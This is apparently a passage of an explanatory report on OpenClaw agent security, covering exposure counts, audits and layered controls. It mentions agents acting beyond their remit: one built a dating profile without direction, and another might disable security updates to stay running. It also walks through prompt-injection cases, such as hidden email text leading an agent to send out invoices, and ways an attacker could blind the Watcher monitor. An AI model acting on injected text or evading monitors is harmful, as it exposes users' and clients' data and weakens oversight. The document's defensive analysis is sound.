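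Counts of exposed OpenClaw instances can depend more on the search query than on the date. Claw Times reports that a Cato Networks researcher ran a live Censys search at RSAC, a security conference in March, and found almost 500,000 instances, up from 230,000 a week earlier. CyberDesserts found 63,070 in Censys data at around the same time. Its figure is the better one for that month because its query is public and requires a recent response from software identified as OpenClaw.

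### Why an exposed gateway may not be exploitable

A scanner shows that a gateway responds, but an attacker also has to get past the login to take it over. Censys found that most of the control panels it could see required a token. An exposed gateway with a long random token and a current version may resist everything except an unreported flaw.

Estimates of how many exposed instances were vulnerable vary, even when based on the same company's data. SecurityScorecard gave 35.4 per cent on its own site, while Infosecurity Magazine reported 63 per cent. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that 12,812 of 40,214 instances, or 32 per cent, were open to remote code execution, so the 63 per cent probably includes less serious weaknesses. Fort repeats other researchers' figure of 93 per cent of about 42,000 instances.

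Scanners usually infer a vulnerability from the software's version or settings, without trying the attack. If SecurityScorecard's figure included CVE-2026-25253, attackers could have taken over some of those gateways only after their owners visited a malicious page. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 instances to earlier breaches, but that doesn't mean anyone broke in through OpenClaw.

Some exposed gateways required no login. The release that introduced the name OpenClaw removed the option to run without one, but Cruz saw the number of gateways with the older Moltbot name still rising afterwards.

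Nora's gateway listens only locally, so none of these counts would include her laptop. An attacker could still have taken control of it in February through CVE-2026-25253, or through ClawJacked if she had chosen a weak password.

### The project's own advisory figures

OpenClaw received 1,309 security advisories through GitHub between 10 January and 30 April 2026, or about 12 a day. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, which leaves 28 in neither group. Of the 109 reports marked critical, they published 14 and closed 95 (87 per cent) as invalid. They closed 54 per cent of the other reports as invalid.

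Steinberger considers some reports worthless, such as "plugins execute code" and "if I already have the token I can do bad things". He blames a flood of AI-written reports and the prestige of finding a flaw in a famous project. The security company Trail of Bits has seen the same problem elsewhere. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* explains that AI models rate everything as critical unless they have a project's own threat model and severity criteria.

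However, the maintainers used their own trust model to decide which reports were "invalid", so the 746 closed reports probably include some real dangers along with the baseless claims. Nobody outside the project has published a review of a sample, so the proportions are unknown.

Even the published reports average nearly five a day. Steinberger concedes that these included real bugs in authentication, sandboxing and approvals. He also writes that most of the fixes address threats from multiple users, which most people who run OpenClaw never face.

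### The Trail of Bits audit

On 21 September 2026, OpenClaw published the results of an audit by Trail of Bits, which ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises. The auditors used OpenAI's Codex to search for flaws and then reviewed the results themselves. They confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. The maintainers fixed all the issues they considered actionable in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33, the second of which is a long-term support release.

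Several causes recurred:

- Permissions did not carry over correctly when one request led to another.
- The code used more than one internal name for the same thing, so a rule for one name could miss the other.
- OpenClaw checked one resource or action and then used a different one.
- A long-running task could keep access that the operator had since revoked.

The last of these would matter if Nora's firm dismissed Tom while his session was still working through the repository. Removing his access would stop new requests but might not stop the session already running. The auditors concluded that the framework must recheck permissions during a task.

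The audit was part of Patch the Planet, a programme that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI. OpenAI also funds OpenClaw's foundation and employs Steinberger, so the audit was not entirely independent of the project's backers.

### Bad code or close inspection?

Much of OpenClaw's advisory count is the result of close inspection of its code. Few people had audited the project when AISLE began its work, and AISLE's AI system soon accounted for 15 of the 73 published advisories. Even a project with poor code will have no advisories if nobody examines it.

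Experts using current AI models also find new flaws in respected projects. In its first week, the Patch the Planet programme found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects, including curl and Python. The maintainers of one project that had passed an audit the year before told Trail of Bits that the programme found nine new vulnerabilities in four days.

The causes of the flaws reflect worse on OpenClaw than their number does. CertiK found that separate modules each had their own code for checking file paths, and Suwansathit and colleagues found the same pattern across the system, with individual functions making their own trust decisions. Fixing one such check leaves the others unchanged. In March, CertiK described gaps between check and execution, and limits that did not carry over to child sessions. The September audit found both kinds of flaw again.

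This suggests that scrutiny revealed an existing design weakness. September's lack of critical findings is still encouraging, given that gateway connections alone had seven critical advisories by mid-April. Comparing OpenClaw's code with that of its rivals would require auditing both with similar effort, and no such comparison has appeared.

### The same mistakes in other frameworks

Langflow, LangChain and n8n are older than OpenClaw and work differently, but they also sit between models, credentials and commands.

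Langflow lets people build agents by connecting boxes on a screen. Versions before 1.3.0 had a web address that checked whether Python code was valid. The address required no login, and the check could run parts of the code, so a stranger could take over the server (CVE-2025-3248). eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* names Langflow among the tools with flaws on the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

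LangChain, a library for building agents, had a flaw (CVE-2025-68664) in how it saved data. If ordinary text imitated LangChain's internal format, the library did not mark such text as plain data. When LangChain loaded the text again, it could mistake it for a trusted object and reveal keys from environment variables. An attacker could supply the text through a prompt injection that influenced the model's output. The maintainers fixed the flaw in December 2025.

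n8n automates tasks across a company's accounts. In versions before 1.121.0, certain workflows with web forms let a stranger read files from the server without logging in (CVE-2026-21858). Those files could include what the stranger needed to pose as an administrator.

LiteLLM also had a serious flaw separate from the hijacked releases in March. Attackers have exploited CVE-2026-42208, which lets them send commands to LiteLLM's database without logging in. According to Censys (2026), one break-in exposes the keys for every model company the victim uses, and the number of LiteLLM servers on the internet had nearly doubled in nine months.

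## Controls that limit what a compromised agent can do

Suppose one hostile email gets through and the model behind Nora's agent starts following a stranger's instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of such a failure into how likely it is and how much damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as people give agents more access.

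Anthropic relies on fixed limits on an agent's file access, network access and execution, rather than only on permission prompts or the model's own caution, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026). If a company's mail server blocks the agent's messages to outsiders, they will stay blocked even if hidden text persuades the agent to send them.

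*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) traces the problem to a single loop that combines untrusted input, autonomous action, add-ons and privileged access. Most controls remove part of that loop, so they also reduce what the agent can do for Nora.

### A separate machine or user account

Nora's agent runs under the same user account she uses for her browser, SSH keys and documents. If she gives the agent its own user account, the operating system will block it from opening her private files. Running it on a separate computer protects her more, because the agent can gain full control of that machine without reaching her laptop.

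OpenClaw gives each agent a workspace, the folder it is supposed to work in, but the folder itself does not stop the agent from accessing files elsewhere. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises a test of version 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini with the sandbox off. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside its workspace, though it refused one request to create a file there. The tester used a small local model, so the refusal is weak evidence of how other models would behave.

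A customer of the password company 1Password installed OpenClaw on their main laptop, then became alarmed at how much it could access. The customer moved it to a dedicated Mac mini and gave it its own email address and password account, "as if it were a new hire".

A clean machine also helps during installation. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* that the guided setup in OpenClaw 2.0 searches the computer for existing logins to AI services. On a clean machine, it finds only the logins the owner has put there.

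Nora would have to buy a second computer for the agent, keep it updated, and copy over any file she wanted the agent to use. An infostealer on her laptop would no longer find the agent's tokens. But the invoice theft would still work, because her mail is on the mail company's server and the agent's token opens it from any machine.

### A sandbox

The May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes a setup in which the gateway stays on the host computer, while the tools that run commands and handle files work inside an isolated environment, normally a Docker container. By default, this container has no network connection, does not receive the host's environment variables and contains only its own working folder. If the bad update to Nora's agenda skill ran its script there, the script would find no token files and could not send anything out directly.

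She would have to turn the sandbox on herself, because version 2.0 still shipped with it off, as ClawBeat notes. Operators can also weaken it without realising:

- **Partial coverage:** a setting called "non-main" sandboxes group chats but leaves the main session on the host. Nora's direct messages may well use the main session, so she needs the setting that covers all sessions.
- **Extra folders:** operators can connect folders on the host to the container, and a manipulated agent can then read them, or change them if the operator allowed writing.
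- **Elevated commands:** an optional tool runs commands outside the sandbox for authorised senders.

The restrictions are inconvenient. Without network access, the agent cannot install software packages, and the standard container lacks Node, a program that many skills need. If a skill needs an API key, the operator has to put the key into the container, where an agent following hostile instructions can again read it.

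The sandbox protects Nora's computer from the agent but not her mailbox, because the gateway and the native plug-ins inside the gateway run outside the sandbox. Her mail connector would therefore still send the invoices.

The word "sandbox" means different things in different products. Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all have one built in, according to Cornelißen's *Agenten-Sandbox* (2026). The sandbox described in Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* restricts only shell commands, while Claude's file tools and MCP servers run outside it. When comparing products, it is useful to check which tools each sandbox covers.

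### NanoClaw, NemoClaw and OpenShell

Because NanoClaw uses containers by default, its users get isolation without reading the documentation, whereas OpenClaw's users have to find the setting.

OpenShell is Nvidia's sandbox runtime, and NemoClaw combines it with OpenClaw. OpenClaw can also use OpenShell directly, instead of Docker. It runs the agent's tools in the OpenShell environment over SSH, in one of two modes. In "mirror" mode, the default, OpenClaw copies the workspace into OpenShell before each command and copies the result back afterwards. In "remote" mode, the working copy stays in OpenShell.

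Mirror mode is convenient for someone who edits the same files as the agent, but it also copies hostile changes back to their computer. A manipulated agent could alter a build script inside OpenShell, and Nora might later run that script on her laptop, outside any sandbox. Remote mode avoids the automatic copying, but rebuilding the sandbox deletes whatever the agent changed there.

| Framework | Isolation if the user changes nothing | A remaining weakness |
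|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw 2.0 | None for the agent's tools | Commands run with the user's own permissions |
| NanoClaw | Containers | The agent can still misuse any folder or account it receives |
| NemoClaw | OpenShell | Hostile notes in the agent's memory still worked in more than half of tests |

Based on the table, NanoClaw and NemoClaw are the better choices for people who won't adjust any settings. The table does not show which has the stronger isolation. Finding out would require running the same escape attempts against each. Nvidia's products have also had serious flaws, including the two OpenShell file flaws in Claw Chain and the NemoClaw setting that exposed Ollama to websites.

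### Separate accounts for the agent

The 1Password customer's agent had its own email address, which is a stronger protection than giving it its own computer. Nora's firm could create an account called "assistant" and forward only client messages and new enquiries to it. Her old mail, salary discussions and password-reset links would stay in her own mailbox, which the agent's token cannot access.

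She could share her calendar with this account and let it propose changes to the code repository but not approve them. The services' logs would then list the assistant's actions under its own name. OpenAI runs persistent agents with a combination of controls, including agent identity, sandboxing, automatic review and monitoring.

The firm would have to pay for another account and maintain the forwarding rule, which will sometimes miss email from a client's new address. People also tend to share another folder whenever the agent lacks something, so after a year it could have nearly as much access as Nora.

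### Narrow, short-lived tokens

Narrow scopes restrict a manipulated agent just as they restrict a thief.

Short-lived tokens protect less against prompt injection than against token theft. Suppose an inbox skill runs for 15 minutes each morning, with a mail token that expires when it finishes. A thief who copied that token could use it for minutes instead of months. But the agent would read a hostile email during the run, while the token still works. If the connector also holds a refresh token, the short lifetime doesn't restrict the agent at all.

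Token expiry helps against a manipulated agent only if something outside the agent decides when to issue each token. Nora could let the agent read her mail every morning but release a token for sending only after she asks it to send a specific message. This would interrupt her more often, and it requires separate scopes for reading and sending, which the mail company may not offer.

### A broker that keeps the secret

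A broker is a service that holds a credential and uses it for the agent. The agent sends a request without the credential. The broker checks the request, adds the credential and forwards it to the destination, and the agent receives only the response. OpenClaw's optional proxy works this way for commands run on the gateway. onecli is an open-source gateway with its own credential store. Constantin (2026) reports in *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* that 1Password has built a version for website logins that keeps the credentials from reaching Claude.

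Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that if credentials never enter the sandbox, "they can't be exfiltrated", whether the cause is a user, the model or an attacker. That is right about the credentials, but the data they give access to needs separate protection. If the hidden text leads the agent to request last month's invoices, a simple broker will act as another confused deputy, adding Nora's token and fetching them.

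A broker with rules can enforce finer limits than the mail company's scopes allow. For example, it could let the agent read messages but not delete them, or block any request that adds a new guest to a meeting.

The broker holds every credential in one place, which makes it an attractive target, as Drift was. Some connectors also have to receive the token directly. After a website login, the browser keeps a session cookie that a thief can often use like a token, so the agent's other tools must not be able to read it.

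### Limits on outgoing connections

An operator can also restrict where the agent may send data. Eclipse Enclave, an open-source sandbox for coding agents, gives each session its own network gateway. The agent can reach only the domains on the operator's list, and the gateway blocks and logs everything else. It also filters the lookups that turn a domain name into a network address, because an attacker can hide stolen data in the name being looked up.

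For Nora's agent, the list might contain the model company, the mail and calendar services, the team chat and the code host. This would stop a malicious script from sending her tokens to an unknown server. It would also stop the agent from researching arbitrary websites for a client, and each new tool might need another entry.

Data can still leave through the approved services because, as Cornelißen points out, a list of domains does not control content. If the list includes the code host, for instance, hidden text could get the agent to upload a file to the attacker's repository there. InfoQ reports that Anthropic revised its containment designs after failures along permitted outgoing paths. For an agent that handles mail, the most obvious path is sending an email.

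### Approval of risky actions

The framework can pause before some actions, show them to the operator and continue only after approval. Because the framework enforces the pause, it would still apply after the compaction that erased Summer Yue's instruction to ask first.

The approval screen should show the recipient and command exactly as they appear in the tool call. If the model writes the explanation instead, a manipulated model could describe a theft as "replying to a client".

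Commands are harder to check than emails. OpenClaw ties an approval to the exact request and, where it can, to the local file that the command uses. But it does not track every way a script can load more code, so Nora could approve a harmless script that loads a file an attacker has changed.

Asking for approval too often makes it useless. Eclipse Enclave warns that confirming every step removes most of an agent's benefit, and it also wears out the person confirming. If the agent asked Nora 50 times a working day and a hostile request arrived once in six months, she would see more than 6,000 harmless requests for each hostile one, and she would probably stop reading them within a week.

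It makes more sense to require the user's approval only for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as writing to a new recipient, paying someone, deleting data or changing the agent's settings. Even then, the user may approve a compromised agent's request to send invoices to "the new accountant" because it looks like something they might have asked for.

### Logging and revocation

Logs and credential revocation can shorten an attack, but they do not stop the first theft. The most useful logs are those the agent cannot edit, such as the mail company's record of what each program read and sent. Logs of this kind survived the Drift thefts.

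OpenClaw 2.0 has an incognito option, off by default, that makes an investigation harder. The conversation stays in the gateway's memory and disappears when the gateway restarts. OpenClaw keeps only records that omit the content, so investigators might learn that the agent ran but not what it had read. Pogorelec points out that the model company still receives every message, and that tools can still change files and contact outside services.

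Nora should also list in advance where to revoke each token. After an attack, she would stop the gateway, revoke the connections at each service and replace the copied keys. She would then need to check the agent's memory, skills and scheduled tasks, because a malicious note or task can remain after every token is replaced. Detailed logs contain private mail, so somebody has to protect them too. The agent can also send a dozen invoices in seconds, long before anyone reads the logs.

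### Separating instructions from data

With the controls described so far, a stranger's email and Nora's request still go into the same input. Deng and colleagues list several attempts to change this, including input filters, queries that keep the prompt and the data in separate parts, and training that rewards models for resisting injected text. These methods make the model more likely to ignore hostile text, but whether it does so still depends on the model.

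Akamai argues for a firmer separation. Akamai's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* holds that prompt engineering cannot achieve it alone, and that it takes separate processing pipelines with different levels of privilege. Suppose a client has emailed to propose a new time for Thursday's call, and Nora asks her agent to move it to whatever time the client suggests. With two models, the request could work like this:

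1. **Plan:** a planning model reads only Nora's request. It writes a fixed plan to find the client's email, extract the proposed time and move the call.
2. **Read:** a second model reads the email. It has no tools, and the framework accepts only a date and time from it.
3. **Check:** the framework confirms that the answer is a valid date and time, without showing the email to the planning model.
4. **Act:** the framework moves the event. The calendar service notifies the guests who were already invited.

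Hidden text in the email could at worst move the call to the wrong time. It could not add a search for invoices, because the framework fixed the list of actions before either model processed the email. The framework also tracks that the plan came from Nora and the time came from an outsider, which addresses part of Hardy's confused deputy problem.

The design works poorly when the content has to determine the actions. If Nora says "do whatever the client asks in this email", nobody can write the plan in advance. Sorting an inbox is easier because the reading model can choose from a fixed set of labels, but an attacker could still get a message marked as urgent. False information also gets through, because a field for an account number will accept a fraudulent one from a supplier's email.

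### What tests of defences have measured

ClawKeeper is a three-part set of defences for OpenClaw. The first part is a set of written safety rules for the agent. The second is a plug-in that checks settings, logs activity and detects changes to important files. The third, the Watcher, is a separate OpenClaw agent that monitors the original agent and can pause it, ask the user to confirm an action or stop the run.

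Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the ClawKeeper defence with 140 attacks, 20 in each of seven categories, against OpenClaw running the model GLM-5. Two people reviewed each run and counted it as a success only if the defence detected and blocked the threat without degrading legitimate functions. The researchers also ran seven other open-source defences on the categories each one supports.

| Attack category | ClawKeeper blocked | Best other defence |
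|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 90% | 65% (ClawSec) |
| Leaked credentials | 85% | 70% (OSPG) |
| Excessive privileges | 85% | 60% (ClawBands) |
| Dangerous commands | 90% | 45% (ClawBands) |
| Changed configuration files | 90% | 65% (SecureClaw) |
| Weak settings | 85% | 65% (ClawBands) |
| Malicious skills | 90% | 60% (Clawscan-Skills) |

ClawKeeper blocked 123 of the 140 attacks. No other defence covered more than three categories, so part of its advantage comes from combining functions that the others offer separately.

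The test did not include a run of OpenClaw without any defence, which is a serious gap because GLM-5 may have refused many of the attacks by itself. If it would have refused half of them, ClawKeeper's contribution is much smaller than 90 per cent. With 20 attacks per category, a score of 90 per cent is also compatible with a true rate from about 70 to 97 per cent. The researchers wrote both the defence and the attacks, which probably favours the defence.

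Liu and colleagues tested ClawKeeper only on attacks and did not measure how it affects ordinary work. A defence could score well on such a test even if it often interrupted harmless tasks. For example, the Watcher interrupts runs that make too many tool calls, and a long but legitimate task could exceed that limit.

The Watcher is independent of the main agent, so a hostile email cannot simply have that agent uninstall it. In a separate test, the Watcher's success rate rose from about 90 to 95 per cent as it processed 100 attacks. But it is also a language model, and the messages it reads may contain hostile text. It relies on plug-ins inside the main agent to send it those messages, so an attacker who disables the plug-ins may leave it with nothing to monitor. Running it locally takes roughly as much computing power as a second OpenClaw, while running it in the cloud sends session data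 to another server.

Two other defences can be compared with an undefended baseline. The warnings that Schmotz and colleagues added to the agent's base instructions cut successful skill attacks by about a third, or by about a sixth when the attacker also controlled the skill's description. When Claude Opus 4.6 used a graphical interface, Anthropic's safeguards cut the attack success rate after 200 attempts by about a quarter. None of these figures covers harmless tasks, so it is unknown how much any of the three defences reduces the agent's usefulness.

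These results support using such defences only in addition to fixed limits. Even if ClawKeeper stops 90 per cent of prompt injection attacks, as reported, one in ten still succeeds.

### Nora's agent with the controls applied

Suppose that the firm's owner learns about the agent and decides to keep it. The firm sets it up again:

- The gateway runs on a small computer of its own, with every session in a sandbox that has no network.
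- The agent has an "assistant" account, which receives client messages and new enquiries. The mail server delivers its messages only to people in the firm.
- It can edit Nora's calendar and propose code changes, but a person must approve the code.
- A broker on another machine holds the account tokens, blocks requests that add new guests to meetings, and allows connections only to the services on the firm's list.

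The agent can still move Thursday's call, and the calendar service will notify the client. It can also sort enquiries and draft replies, but Nora has to send the replies herself. It can no longer do web research for her, answer clients automatically or search her older mail.

| Attack | What the controls prevent | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text asks for invoices | The assistant's mailbox holds few invoices, and the agent cannot email outsiders | Theft of recent client messages through a shared meeting |
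| The agenda skill's update tries to copy tokens | The script finds no tokens and has no network | The skill's written instructions can still misdirect the agent |
| An infostealer runs on Nora's laptop | The agent's tokens are on other machines | The thief can take Nora's own logins and message the agent from her Telegram account |
| Tom asks about salaries | The agent has no access to that mail | Tom can read client messages |
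| The agent forgets to ask before deleting | It can delete only forwarded copies | It can still delete calendar events |
| A supplier's email contains false bank details | Nothing stops the agent from saving them | Nora may pay the thief |
| Hidden text asks for a back door in a client's website | The agent cannot put code online by itself | A reviewer may approve the change without noticing |

In the first remaining theft, the attacker poses as a new customer and books a call with Nora. He then sends an enquiry with hidden instructions for the agent to copy other clients' messages into the description of that meeting. He is already a guest, so the broker's rule against new guests does not apply, and the calendar service shows him the new description. The firm could block changes to descriptions too, but then the agent couldn't add agendas.

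The bank fraud doesn't require stolen data. None of these technical controls checks whether the claims in an email are true, so Nora still has to phone the supplier on a number she already has.

This arrangement is much better than the original, in which one email could expose years of correspondence. If the firm had time for only two changes, the separate account and the rule against outside mail would probably help most against data theft. The sandbox matters more against malicious skills.

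### Agents that staff install without permission

The firm could apply these controls only because the owner found out about the agent. Perry (2026), in *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, describes the software as a privileged access problem, a term that security teams normally use for administrators' accounts. An employee can create such access in an afternoon without asking an administrator. An organisation can look for these agents in several places:

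- **Work computers:** device management software can list installed programs, running processes and telltale folders such as .openclaw.
- **Account connections:** administrators of mail, calendar and code services can often see which outside programs staff have authorised, and with which scopes.
- **Network traffic:** a laptop that contacts a model company and Telegram every morning before its owner arrives deserves a question.
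- **Expenses:** a claim for model usage may be the first sign in a small firm.

Each method misses some agents. A search of work computers would find Nora's agent but miss one that runs on a personal laptop and connects to her work mail. The list of account connections would include that one, but might show only the mail connector's name, not OpenClaw's. A connection made with an API key that an employee copied by hand might not appear on the list. Internet-wide scans would miss the agents on both computers if their gateways kept the local-only default.

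Many mail services also let administrators require approval before staff connect an outside program, which works better than searching for unapproved connections later. A complete ban may push people towards personal accounts that the firm cannot inspect. When the firm finds an agent, deleting the software is not enough, because its tokens may still work until someone revokes them.

### The NIST concept paper on agent identity

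These searches are difficult partly because an agent usually acts under its user's name. To address this, the US standards agency NIST proposed a project on 5 February 2026 that would demonstrate how organisations can apply existing identity standards and practices to software agents, especially AI agents (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*).

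The NIST document is a concept paper, so it sets no requirements. NIST asked organisations how they use agents, what problems agents create that other software does not, and which standards and technologies they rely on. It asked in more detail how to identify an agent, decide what it may do, audit its actions and establish who was responsible for them. It also asked about controls that prevent prompt injection or limit its effects. The comment period ended on 2 April, and that month NIST's page for the paper still listed only the February draft.

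An agent identity would let Nora's mail company record that a message was sent by "Nora's assistant, acting for Nora" instead of just "Nora". The company could then find the agent in its logs, give it fewer rights than Nora has and revoke its access without locking her out. The company would still not know whether Nora or text hidden by a stranger had prompted the message.

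## Who is responsible for securing the ecosystem

Suppose hidden text in a stranger's email makes Nora's agent send last month's invoices to an outside address. The agent ran on OpenClaw's code with a skill from ClawHub, called a commercial model, and sent the email with a valid token from the firm's email provider. Each of the organisations behind those parts could have made the theft harder, but several disclaim responsibility for such thefts in their published terms.

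### What each party can see and change

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it has accepted in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | Code and bug reports, but not normally a user's agent at work | Defaults and fixes for everyone who updates | Flaws that get past a login, policy or sandbox |
| Registry operator | Published versions, scan results and user reports | Listings, warnings and publishers' accounts | Flaws in the registry itself, and moderation of unsafe listings |
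| Add-on authors | Their own code and anything it sends back | The add-on, including later updates | ClawHub's rules against misleading descriptions and undeclared permissions |
| Model providers | The text that the agent sends to the model | The model, its filters and who may use it | Little: Anthropic makes the account holder responsible |
| Services that issue tokens | Requests made with each token | Available scopes, consent screens and revocation | Varies by company |
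| Deployers | Their own accounts, computers and logs | Whether staff may use agents, and with which accounts | Contracts with their clients, and their privacy notices |
| Individual users | The chat, approval requests and sent mail | The model, skills, scopes and settings | The role of trusted operator, in OpenClaw's terms |

The model provider has the best view of the invoice theft because the hidden paragraph, Nora's instructions and the tool call that sends the invoices all pass through its servers. The mail company sees only an ordinary message with attachments. But the model provider doesn't know whether the recipient is Nora's accountant. If Nora ran a model on her own computer, no outside company would see the whole attack.

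Some of the written commitments are narrower than a user might expect. In early 2026, OpenClaw's security policy gave an installed plug-in the same trust as any other code on the gateway's computer. A plug-in that read a user's keys did not, by that fact alone, count as a flaw in OpenClaw. A valid report had to show that the plug-in had crossed a security boundary, for example by loading without authentication.

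ClawHub divides responsibility in a similar way. OpenClaw's *Security* accepts reports about ClawHub's website, downloads, scanning and moderation, but directs reports about a skill's own code to its author. ClawHub does not patch other people's add-ons. If a flaw in the agenda skill exposes Nora's calendar and the skill's author has lost interest, ClawHub can hide the listing, but nobody has agreed to fix the skill.

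ClawHub also keeps flaws in its hosted service private unless they affected real users or require users to act. This is reasonable for a bug that ClawHub can fix on its own servers. The policy gives malicious content that reaches users "because of a platform failure" as one example of a real effect. It doesn't settle whether a scanner that misses a malicious skill counts as such a failure, the case that matters most to Nora.

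Anthropic's terms make customers responsible "for all activity under the account", which would include what Nora's agent did on a stranger's instructions. But the clause governs her relationship with Anthropic and does not determine what her firm owes its clients.

Those clients did not agree to any of these terms. People who don't use an agent can also be harmed without any data theft. In February, a computer science student found that his OpenClaw agent had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening matches without his explicit direction. The news agency AFP found another profile on the site that used a Malaysian model's photos without her consent.

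### The case for holding the operator responsible

Nora chose to connect her work mail, and only she knows which messages are sensitive and whether Tom should read them. The maintainers give her the software free, under a licence that disclaims any warranty, and they cannot inspect her set-up. The same defaults may suit a programmer who runs OpenClaw on a spare computer with no private files.

Stricter settings also have drawbacks for other users. In his defence of the project on OpenClaw's website, Steinberger writes that the maintainers tightened lists of approved commands and accepted that people whose single-machine set-ups were fine would lose some functions. On this view, a firm that shares an agent should do the extra work of separating its users and credentials.

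The argument is strong for a developer who reads the documentation. One maintainer, known as Shadow, warned on Discord that the project was "far too dangerous" for anyone who couldn't run a command line. But in its founding announcement on OpenClaw's website, the foundation says its mission is to bring personal AI to everyone, and it celebrates users who had never written a line of code. It is hard to recruit these people and also expect them to design their own security boundary.

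The Register made a similar complaint about version 2.0, which it thought made OpenClaw easier to install but not secure by default. Holding operators responsible also does little for Nora's employer, who made none of the choices.

### The case for safer defaults

A default setting stays in place for operators who don't know they can change it. The maintainers can change a default once for all new installations, whereas thousands of operators would each have to find the setting, understand it and turn it on. The maintainers have already made similar choices by requiring pairing codes for strangers and removing the option to run a gateway without a login.

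Palo Alto Networks argues more broadly that OpenClaw lacks enforceable boundaries between untrusted content and the powerful tools that content can influence. If that is right, better settings can reduce the damage but cannot fix the design.

Turning the sandbox on by default would break many skills, and frustrated users might switch it off or give it access to their whole disk. NanoClaw's container default shows that a project can ship with isolation, but it doesn't show how many users keep it on.

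The sandbox wouldn't have stopped the invoice theft in any case, because Nora's mail connector runs outside it. A better default against this attack would be to require approval before the agent emails a new address. This would occasionally interrupt her, but she wouldn't need to understand containers.

### Steinberger's case for security in public

Steinberger argues that OpenClaw became safer quickly because it was open. Outsiders could find and fix flaws, and the companies that use the software had a reason to help. He describes several changes to how the project works:

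- The maintainers moved functions out of the core and into plug-ins, so a compromised library has fewer ways to reach users.
- A second person now shares the work of releases, which Steinberger once made alone, and each release has to pass set checks and get a sign-off.
- Automated tests run an agent's tasks on every proposed change, where the project used to wait for somebody's laptop.
- Code scanners look for weak changes before the maintainers merge them.

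He also objects that security researchers earn more credit for reporting a frightening flaw than for fixing it. Other projects have had the same trouble. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, ended their bug bounty in January after a flood of plausible but worthless reports.

The September audit had no critical findings, which supports his account of the code. But making code open doesn't ensure that anyone will inspect it. In mid-February, OpenClaw had 3,400 open pull requests, and Fort wrote that very few people were auditing it despite its popularity.

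Openness also does less to fix problems that everyone can already see. Version 2.0 still shipped with the sandbox off by default, although that default had never been secret.

Moving functions into plug-ins shrinks the code that every user runs, but anyone who still needs those functions has to install plug-ins, which are trusted as much as local code. Unless the project maintains the plug-in, part of the responsibility for security moves from the project's maintainers to an author whom the user may know nothing about.

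### The case for registries to answer for what they distribute

ClawHub decides which skills people can find, sees every version and can ban a publisher. Nora can do none of this. OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*, an earlier ClawHub page, told users to "install only content you understand and trust". But Nora cannot read a script, and a skill written in plain English can mislead her as easily as it misleads her agent.

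ClawHub has already accepted considerable responsibility. It scans and moderates listings, and OpenClaw's rules forbid inflating download counts and publishing hundreds of listings that have little use or barely differ from one another. Moderators could use the second rule against an account like hightower6eu before anyone identifies its malware.

The dispute is over who is responsible for harm from skills that scanners miss. If ClawHub had to compensate everyone hurt by such a skill, it would probably have to shrink from tens of thousands of listings to the few that people could review by hand, because its scanners are too inaccurate to rely on. Some users might prefer a smaller registry, but it would exclude most hobbyist authors.

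It is more workable to hold a registry responsible for how soon it acts on a credible report and whether it warns people who have already installed the reported skill. ClawHub was slow to act on omnicogg, which stayed available for about two months after JFrog exposed it.

### The case for action by model and service providers

Model providers and mail companies can protect people who never change a setting. When a provider trains a model to better resist hidden instructions, all its customers benefit. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens, which cut off the thieves' access to every affected Salesforce account on the same day.

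The mail company could have prevented the invoice theft by offering a scope that lets an agent write drafts but not send them. Nora cannot create that scope herself, and setting up her own broker takes skill. If the option appeared on the consent screen, she could choose it with one click.

Model providers and email companies have limited insight into what their customers are doing, however. If a model provider blocked every email containing an invoice, it would also stop a lot of legitimate bookkeeping. An email company that restricts outside agents gives an advantage to any agent it sells itself. A commercial provider's filters also wouldn't protect people who run open models on their own computers.

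### What the disagreement turns on

Responsibility depends largely on whether a theft counts as a security failure when every program used only the access it had. OpenClaw's maintainers generally close reports of such cases. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told the US government that federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The project may therefore not count the invoice theft, and the theft may fit badly into an official incident report, even though Nora's clients have lost their privacy.

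People also disagree about whether ordinary users can make the choices they would be responsible for under the operator argument. The share of OpenClaw operators who leave the sandbox off is unknown. Experience with other software makes it plausible that most users keep the defaults, but this is still an assumption for OpenClaw. The maintainers could test it with an opt-in survey of settings.

In filings summarised by Wallsten and Oh Lam of the Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, several companies reject the idea that the model alone can keep agents secure. Perplexity, Elastic, CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, want at least one fixed check outside the model. Somebody has to build that check into a framework, a mail service or a company's network, so improving the model does not relieve parties other than its developer of responsibility.

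The maintainers and the mail company seem to have the easiest fixes for the invoice theft, while the firm is best placed to decide whether an agent should read invoices at all. Blaming only Nora would give all three little reason to change anything.

### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance for organisations. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* sorts the risks into five categories:

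- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its task needs, such as an email assistant that can write to any inbox.
- **Design and configuration:** a system checks permissions once at start-up and then relies on an answer that has become out of date.
- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in a harmful way. Told to keep a system running, it might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
- **Structure:** an error or attack spreads through connected agents and tools.
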